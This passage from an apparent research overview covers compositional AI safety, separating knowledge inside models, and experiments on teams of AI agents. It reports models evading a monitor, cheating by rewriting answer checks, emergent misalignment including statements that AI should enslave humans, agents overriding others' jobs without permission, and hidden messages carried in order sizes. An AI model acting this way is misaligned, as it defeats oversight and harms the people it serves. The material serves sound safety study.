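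A weak connection can also be dangerous. Simon's theory measures how strongly parts affect each other, not how much the effects matter. Two departments might exchange ten thousand emails a year, of which only one contains the password to the company's bank account, but that one email could let someone empty the account. The theory also assumes that effects grow in proportion to their causes, as the flow of heat does. If one of the rooms contained a chemical that ignited at 30 degrees, a slight leak of heat could burn down the building.

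Simon recognised that one part may be strongly connected to most of the others. In an economy, for example, consumers buy from nearly every industry. A model or database that all the AI components in a system use is another such part. A fault in it could affect every component at once, however little the components communicate with each other.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers can state exactly how components depend on each other, instead of assuming that they are nearly independent. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component has a guarantee that holds if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers then check that the other components' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

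This would have caught the problem with the heater and the air conditioner. The heater might be guaranteed to switch off within an hour, assuming nothing else is cooling the room. The air conditioner comes with no guarantee that it won't cool the room, so the check fails before anyone plugs them in.

Often each component relies on the other. In the tyre factory, a boiler supplies steam to a press, and the press sends warm water back to the boiler. They might have these guarantees:

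- *Boiler.* If the returning water has stayed below 90 degrees so far, the steam pressure will stay below 15 bar for the next second.
- *Press.* If the steam pressure has stayed below 15 bar so far, the returning water will stay below 90 degrees for the next second.

This works even though it looks circular. If both limits hold at the start, neither machine can be the first to break its limit, because each can do so only after the other has. Both limits therefore hold for as long as the guarantees do.

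The same reasoning fails for promises that something good will eventually happen. Suppose a buyer promises to pay once the goods arrive, and a seller promises to send the goods once the buyer has paid. Both can keep their promises forever without any goods or money changing hands. Engineers therefore have to treat a guarantee like "the pressure never exceeds 15 bar" differently from one like "every order eventually arrives".

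People can use assume-guarantee reasoning without understanding how the boiler works inside, but they need good evidence that the guarantee is true. Such evidence is much harder to get for a language model than for a boiler. A company could wrap the model in a simple program that blocks any output outside a stated range, and make the guarantee about the program instead.

### Secure systems that leak when people connect them

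In the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have a security property that the combined system lacks. The property he examined applies to computers that handle both secret and public information. It requires, roughly, that someone who sees only the public information can learn nothing about the secret messages that arrive.

In his example, two machines receive secret messages and send secret messages of their own at random. At some point each machine publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even.

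The public can't learn anything from a single machine's announcement about the messages it received. If the total is odd, an outsider may have sent one message, or the machine may have sent one itself.

Now suppose an engineer connects the machines so that each sends all its messages to the other, and both stop counting at the same moment. Each message between them adds one to both totals, while a message from outside adds one to only one.

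| Messages between the machines | Secret messages from outside | First machine announces | Second machine announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | odd | odd |
| 8 | none | even | even |
| 7 | one, to the first machine | even | odd |
| 8 | one, to the first machine | odd | even |

If the announcements differ, the public knows that a secret message has arrived from outside, even though neither machine has broken its own rule. The random messages hid the secret while the machines were separate, but once the machines are connected, the public can cancel out the randomness by comparing the announcements.

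An auditor can tell whether an agent has overspent by looking at what it did. But to tell whether a system keeps a secret, the auditor must also consider what else could have happened and whether the public would have seen the same thing. Connecting two systems can rule out some of the alternatives that had left the public uncertain about the secret.

McCullough also found a stricter property, which he called *restrictiveness*. When systems with this property are connected, the combined system has it too. Designers can therefore build secure systems from secure parts if they choose a security property that carries over in this way, though it may be stricter than each part would need on its own.

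### Two components and a forbidden ability

A more recent result is about what components can do rather than what they reveal. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) represents an AI system as a set of abilities, with rules for how some lead to others. A rule applies only when all the abilities it requires are present.

The central example has three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. One component has only u₁ and another has only u₂. Neither can reach f alone, so each passes a safety check. Combined, they have both u₁ and u₂, so they can reach f.

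In the tyre factory, u₁ might be reading the staff's medical records and u₂ might be emailing people outside the company. The forbidden ability is sending medical records to outsiders. An agent in the personnel department can read the records but has no email account, and an agent in the sales department can send emails but cannot read the records. A manager who tested each agent alone would find nothing wrong.

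Two safe components can form an unsafe system only if some rule requires at least two abilities to produce another. If every rule required only one, each ability the components could reach together would already be reachable by one of them alone.

Spera describes the counterexample as "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own. The example still refutes the general claim that a system must be safe if each component is, but it doesn't show that safe components usually make an unsafe system.

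To find out how common joint dependencies are, Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools to complete a task. In 42.6 per cent of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier abilities together. The figure was 47.4 per cent in one collection, ToolBench, and 36.5 per cent in the other, TaskBench. Most such dependencies are harmless. For instance, a travel program looking for the best price for a trip may need the results of a flight search and a hotel search as well as the customer's preferences.

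The 42.6 per cent figure shows that tests of single components, or of simple chains in which each step needs only the one before, would miss a kind of dependency that occurs often. It doesn't estimate how often combinations are dangerous, and Spera doesn't claim that it does. The count is somewhat uncertain, because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench and people checked only a tenth of the records. Spera planned to repeat the count on two other collections. He works for Minerva CQ, and the methods are the subject of a provisional patent.

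Spera also gives an exact test for whether a group of components is safe. The group is unsafe if and only if its components' combined abilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning a set of abilities that leads to a forbidden ability but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. In the example, u₁ and u₂ form such a set.

A computer can run this test quickly without listing these sets. It pools the components' abilities, applies the rules until nothing new appears, and checks whether the result includes anything forbidden. Spera's claim that even recognising a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard seems to be mistaken. By the paper's own definitions, a computer only has to apply the rules to the whole set, and then again with each member left out in turn.

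The hard part is writing down the rules, because someone has to think of the dangerous combinations, including ones less obvious than access to both medical records and an email account. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, so if one in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about five to find. General-purpose models make the list of combinations even harder to complete, because nobody knows everything they can do.

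The model also simplifies how components interact. It treats a group as if its members shared all their abilities, so it can't represent a gateway that stops the personnel agent from passing records to the sales agent, even though such a gateway could make the pair safe. It can't represent a protective component either, because in the model, removing a member from a safe group always leaves a safe group. A real kitchen with a stove and a smoke alarm may be safe enough, but removing the alarm makes it more dangerous.

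### When safety does carry over

Guarantees about components can add up to a guarantee about the whole system, but only if people state exactly what property they want and choose one that survives when they connect the parts. The declared interfaces must also cover every way the parts affect each other, leaving no hidden route for information.

Interfaces are easiest to make complete when designers control the surroundings, as in the proposal for a kettle factory run entirely by machines. In ordinary surroundings, components also affect each other through shared power supplies, shared budgets and the people who use them. Leaving such a connection out of the interfaces can lead to an accident in which no component fails.

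The components also have to stay the same after the check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety arguments in aviation and nuclear power depend on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Modern AI systems often lack all of these. If a company rents a model and the supplier changes it without notice, the company's evidence about the old version may no longer apply.

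Hidden routes are hard to rule out because almost anything one component does that another can observe could carry information. Simon's paper includes an example, though he uses it to explain how people solve problems. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve them one at a time, in about 500 attempts. The lock becomes almost useless because of a sound that is not part of its intended interface.

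Even a declared interface can carry hidden messages. Suppose the agent that buys steel may order any whole number of tonnes from 1 to 100. Each order could carry up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to anyone who sees it and knows the code, so 50 orders could spell out about 70 letters. The factory could limit each order to two bits by allowing only 25, 50, 75 or 100 tonnes, but it would sometimes have to buy steel it didn't need.

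Some guarantees hold for the whole system even if its components communicate secretly. Spending caps are an example, because the bank enforces them regardless of how the agents reason or what they tell each other. To limit ten buying agents to £5 million in total, the directors can cap each agent at £500,000, though some agents may then run out while others have money left. Or they can ask the bank to cap the agents' shared account. Both arrangements limit only how much the agents spend, so the agents could still spend the entire £5 million on steel and leave the factory without any rubber.

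## Experiments on keeping knowledge and behaviour separate inside one model

Engineers can check a boiler and a press separately because only a few pipes connect them. A neural network isn't divided into separate parts like this. Training adjusts all the parameters together, so the same ones may help a model write a poem, debug a program and describe a virus. If people could separate these abilities, they could give the tyre factory's steel buyer a model that understands contracts but doesn't know how to break into computers.

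Researchers have tried to keep knowledge and behaviour separate inside one model by leaving a subject out of the training data, steering knowledge of it into parameters they can delete, and building networks with fewer internal connections.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

*Data filtering* is a modest relative of Drexler's knowledge metering. It removes one subject from an otherwise broad education. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried it on knowledge related to biological weapons, with a filter that has two stages:

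1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, which learned from examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous.

The filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document the list catches, about 8 per cent of the total.

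The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, and gave them multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original four-option test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

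Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant research. This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and connect to a search engine, although people with a search engine could also find the research themselves. It can be an advantage in a model that stays on a company's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The boundary on the model's knowledge would then be ordinary access control on a database.

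They also tried teaching the models false biology, which worked badly. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making the subject more familiar.

### A test on a model with nearly three trillion parameters

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model more than 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (its parameters), which nobody can recall once other people have downloaded them. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

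Moonshot noticed that its models got better at hacking as it expanded the later stages of their training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both but kept ordinary programming, then tested whether the model could take control of software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task.

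*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version, without that material, solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The new model therefore gained 57 points with the security material and 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on that material.

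General ability probably filled most of the gap. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas, all of which ordinary programming teaches. The facts in *Deep Ignorance* are different because a model cannot deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment and has to read about them. Filtering may therefore work much better on facts than on skills.

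Another possible explanation is that the source code and hint supplied in the test may have replaced some of the missing knowledge, much as the research summaries did in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing spent on later training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so removing material from the later stages could not make its successor ignorant of hacking. The extra training also makes K3 a poor baseline for judging the filter, so it is much fairer to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro.

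Even that comparison may rest on very few tasks. The four scores on Moonshot's test, including 85.7 per cent for a rival model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test has only 21 tasks, the filter made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. One company's result on its own test also can't show what would happen if developers removed the material from the beginning, or removed a different subject.

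Outside tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, tested in December on three new simulated networks, matched a model Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot may have kept its promise not to extend the frontier, but the model is still very capable at hacking despite the filter.

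### Putting a subject where people can delete it

Filtering also gives every user the same gaps. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, but most other customers don't. A company could train a separate model for each kind of customer, but training five models would cost about five times as much as training one.

*Gradient routing* is a cheaper way to get a similar result. During training, a computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. This list of effects is the *gradient*, and training uses it to adjust the parameters. Gradient routing controls which parameters each example can adjust. In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, people who want a model without biology would:

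1. reserve a small set of parameters for biology
2. let examples labelled as biology adjust only the reserved parameters
3. switch the reserved parameters off for examples that are clearly about something else, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them
4. let uncertain examples adjust everything
5. set the reserved parameters to zero when training ends.

The researchers tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. When performance on other subjects was equal, their model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. Training took about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

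The method also works fairly well when some labels are missing. Once some labelled examples have stored biology knowledge in the reserved parameters, unlabelled biology examples mostly adjust those same parameters. Researchers call this *absorption*. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less knowledge into the rest of the network.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The network has a large core that is always on and four small modules, which cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A company could then apply *least privilege*, the rule that each component gets only the access its task requires, to a model's knowledge. The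 vaccine laboratory would get the virology module but not the other three.

To measure the separation, the researchers compared each version with an ordinary model trained on all the data. The score for a subject is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict text on that subject equally well, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. In a small test with children's stories, subjects the researchers kept scored 0.95 on average, and one they removed scored 0.61. When half the training data had no labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with the modules. They scored 0.85 with filtering, because filtering lets every unlabelled document through.

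Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English, which every version has. The score therefore can't fall to zero, and a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model still has 60 per cent of its virology knowledge.

The researchers trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. Performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew, so larger models did not work out the missing material on their own. But the researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and they tested how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, the stage at which Kimi's hacking improved so much.

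### Experts and local connections

Many large models, including Kimi K3, are *mixture-of-experts* networks. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of the experts. If one expert did all the hacking, Moonshot could have deleted it.

The experts seldom match subjects that people would recognise. The router learns whatever division helps it to predict text, and Roland and colleagues cite research showing that this does not reliably separate one field from another. An earlier design called DEMix assigned each expert a subject in advance. It did badly when some subjects had little data, because every expert had to learn basic language again from its own small share. Ngo made the same objection to dividing AI into services. The shared core in the newer design largely resolves it, but nobody can delete anything that ends up in the core.

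Designers could also limit the connections themselves. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from simpler kinds of model, such as one that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a case:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

If y is the price of a house, x₁ might be its floor area and x₂ its distance from a station. Each fact has its own term, so people can inspect or remove one term without disturbing the others. But the formula can't capture that a garage is worth more where street parking is scarce. Adding terms for such combinations makes the model more accurate but harder to separate into parts. Models with simple, separate steps often beat neural networks on data that fits in a spreadsheet, but not on language or images, where combinations matter much more.

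Researchers can also train neural networks with a penalty on connections between units. Seet and colleagues report that one such method, brain-inspired modular training, made networks more modular and only slightly less accurate. Researchers have shown this only on small tasks. The case for local connections in large language models still rests mostly on analogy.

### Narrow training with broad effects

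People might want to separate behaviour as well as knowledge. A company that trains a model for one job would like the model's behaviour on other tasks to stay the same.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, while the original model gave none.

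In a second experiment, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure examples to use in a class. That model behaved normally on the other questions, so the flawed code alone did not cause the first model's behaviour. Training seems to have taught the first model something about the kind of assistant it was, as well as a way of writing code.

Later research supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an internal pattern in an OpenAI model that was most active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

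Training a model to write careless code can make it behave badly on other subjects too. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, because that fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network. Developers can therefore make a narrow change, but they have to train for it deliberately and know which other behaviour to protect.

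Filters that judge one document at a time have a related problem, because training documents that are harmless on their own can have harmful effects together.

### Confining a bad habit

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers could let a model learn a bad habit, in this case cheating, and then delete it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including any cheating that the scoring system does not detect.

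Having a monitor deduct points for cheating can teach a model to evade the monitor, as happened with written reasoning. In one of the paper's small examples, a model earned a point for answering a question such as "What color is a banana?" Because of a mistake in the scoring, it also earned a tenth of a point for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected the first three words but not "indeed". When the model was penalised for the words the monitor detected, it learned to write "indeed" all the time.

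Ward and colleagues instead add two sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to throw away. When the monitor flags an answer, the model still gets its full score, but training adjusts only the second set. Other answers adjust both sets. The model gains nothing by evading the monitor, because the monitor never affects its score.

The test used a model with 8 billion parameters and an arithmetic game. For example, the model might have to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It also submitted the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, or by deleting the rule about using each number once. The monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

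| Training method | How often the model cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| Penalty for cheating that the monitor caught | about 26%, by deleting the rule |
| New parameters but no routing | about 22% |
| Routing, then deletion | 1.6% |

After the deletion, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before training.

Before the deletion, the cheating had spread to a different set of programming problems, where the model cheated about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent before training. It mostly did so by copying the expected answers into its program, which was impossible in the arithmetic game. Deleting the parameters brought the rate down to 10 per cent. This is encouraging because it suggests that a habit can spread to new tasks and still be stored in parameters that people can delete. But the spread was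 limited, and in four of five versions that looked less like the original game, the model cheated about as rarely as before training.

The method can also remove useful skills, because answers that the monitor doesn't flag adjust both sets of parameters. In some tasks the model came to cheat every time, which left no honest answers for training to strengthen. It is also unclear why the method works, and the researchers found only weak evidence that absorption explains it. They tested monitors that follow simple rules, but not monitors that are themselves language models. They also did not test whether routing prevents the broad hostility that Betley and colleagues found.

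### How hard people have tried to undo the separations

Someone who downloads a model can retrain it. Most methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, so separations made earlier in training have to withstand more retraining than that.

| What people separated | Parameters in the largest model | Attempt to undo it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
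| Biology, by filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Retraining on 305 million tokens | Largely held |
| The same | 6.9 billion | Retraining, with the relevant research in the prompt | Failed |
| Biology, by routing (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Retraining on 92 million tokens | Knowledge fully restored |
| Four subjects, by routing (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Retraining on about 0.5 million tokens | Held about as well as filtering |
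| Cheating, by routing (Ward and colleagues) | 32 billion | A prompt telling the model to cheat | No cheating in 99 tasks |
| Hacking, by filtering (Moonshot) | Nearly 3 trillion | None needed | Model solved 81% of tasks |

The routed model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as did a model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology and neighbouring subjects. Routing therefore left almost nothing that made relearning quicker, which makes the return of biology less of a failure for the method. After a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model, relearning took only 13 million tokens.

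All of these attempts were small. The largest took about 17 hours on two chips, which a small company could easily afford. The attack on the 5-billion-parameter model used only about one six-hundredth as much text, and its designers expect that a larger attack would recover some of the knowledge.

The 32-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run on records of AI agents doing programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. A model trained with all the cheating examples filtered out still cheated about 30 per cent of the time when prompted to, as did the model before training, so filtering did not remove the ability to work out how to cheat. Without that prompt, most of the methods held the rate of cheating below about 5 per cent, and the advantage of routing was much less clear.

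The evidence is therefore strongest for keeping facts out of models with a few billion parameters. For skills that overlap with ordinary work, the only test on one of the largest models left most of the skill in place.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent users from retraining it, so a weaker separation may be good enough. But if the company serves several versions of one model, the removed knowledge remains in a module that is switched off. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on fully restored the model's knowledge of that module's subject. The company would have to protect the switch like any other access control, because anyone who gained access to it could undo the separation without retraining the model.

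## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Even if developers could control exactly what each model knows, several models might still behave badly together. Researchers test this by giving the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Because the model is the same in both cases, any difference in the results must come from how people arranged the work.

### Teams that took less care

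*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which more profitable answers tended to be more harmful. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as business consultants. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending.

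An AI judge scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical. The teams' proposals scored higher as business plans.

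The agents' messages suggest why. An agent whose only job was to forecast revenue didn't consider whether the plan was fair to customers. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes in experiments with five Claude models. In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

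No program could both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how to trade one off against the other.

In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs missed about 16 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about five or less for the other two models.

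Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The coders were less likely to run the finished program on real records, so they often didn't find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the figure is weaker evidence of cause than it may seem.

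In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90. Half the articles were misinformation, and these tended to be more popular. Teams again did worse, but the same behaviours explained much less of the gap, only 16 per cent, which could be chance. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at three points. A good result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another.

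### What made the teams safer

The table shows how many percentage points several arrangements added, compared with an ordinary team, to the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were genuine. The figures are estimates across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
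| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, a statement of what the whole program had to achieve. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious when writing their own parts. The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead alone on the news task could be due to chance.

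Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Shen and colleagues had earlier seen reviewers in their own teams tend to run the existing tests and approve the work, which is a likely reason.

The most effective remedy conflicts with least privilege, because the safety lead could change any file in the project, far more access than a coder needs to write one part. A company might prefer that coders report problems to a manager who cannot edit anything. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a version of this, but it did not reliably close the gap.

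Using a better model does not reliably close the gap either. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. However, the newer models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview showed large gaps on the sepsis task in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built.

A manager who tested the eight parts of the sepsis program separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them. The missed patients would show up only when someone ran the whole program on real records. That test takes little effort, but many of the teams didn't do it.

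These experiments were designed to make safety and money conflict, so they can't show how often teams do worse in everyday work. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, although the teams' programs did save money. Most of the evidence is about Claude. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents for two GPT models, one of which already scored low on ethics when it worked alone.

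### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people who have to share something. It compared these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The researchers chose requests that one agent could easily handle alone, so tests of single agents would have given little warning of what happened when the agents interacted.

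In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed jobs worth 64 per cent of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value raised scores at every team size. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

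Another problem was that agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have thought it was a good thing.

A lead did not help in another setting, where agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip. In each scenario, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

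The separate agents had passed the request on in at least 94 per cent of completed orders, but the agent that placed the order had read it beforehand in only 47 to 67 per cent.

Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which Opus 5 had failed and tried them again with different remedies:

| Change | Failed runs that now met the request |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% |
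| The software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% |

In a separate test, the agents received written rules against ordering too early and overriding each other. They did better but remained well below the coordinator, and they still overrode each other. Unlike the block on unread messages, which was a boundary, the written rules were requests that the agents could ignore.

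Instructions were enough in a third setting, a fully booked clinic where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. Being able to message each other lowered the teams' success rate from 81 per cent to 69.5 per cent in directly comparable runs.

The agents failed mainly because they were too reluctant to move a routine appointment, and often booked the urgent patient for a later day. When the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call, their success rate rose to 95 per cent. The coordinator achieved 84 per cent without these instructions and might also have improved with them.

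The best remedy was therefore a lead agent in one setting, an enforced check in another and clearer instructions in the clinic. People could tell which remedy a group needed only after watching it fail. A single coordinator would avoid much of this trouble, but it would see everyone's requests, and people from rival companies may not want to share one.

### The same agents in different groups

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why testing agents separately may not be enough. In its experiment, groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how many of them asked to use a particular resource. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In some groups every agent saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one.

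Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers, each in nine prompts, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping differed. With the model Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when their members shared a number and 7.25 when they didn't. With Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25.

Sol's agents chose the resource about equally often with shared numbers (160 times out of 216) and with different ones (158 times). Agents with identical prompts probably tended to make the same choice, so some groups sent too many requests to the resource and others too few.

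Testing every agent alone on every prompt could not have predicted this difference, because the two sets of tests would have been the same. The remedy made the agents less alike without changing the model. It did not work for Haiku, which always chose the same resource, whatever number it was given.

### How mistakes spread

A team's structure also affects what happens when one of its agents makes a mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, programming and web research.

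| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their answers | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss their answers in rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 |

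The error amplification figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra computing goes on failures of coordination, not how much more often independent agents failed. They failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.4 per cent for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the teams, error amplification by itself no longer predicted how well the teams performed.

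The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, because several agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Independent agents succeeded only 17 per cent of the time.

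One Minecraft task was to make a wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall in three steps. A centralised team gave one agent the job of finding the recipe and another the job of checking the materials, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did anything useful. The task didn't divide naturally into parts, and Ngo had said something similar about writing an essay.

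The comparison is somewhat unfair to teams. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement about the same amount of computing, so each member of a team had less to work with. A company might be willing to pay for more. The program that combined the independent agents' answers also didn't compare them or take a vote, so it couldn't correct mistakes.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a mistake in a team as if it were an infection. Early on, the mistake spreads if

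βρ(A) > δ,

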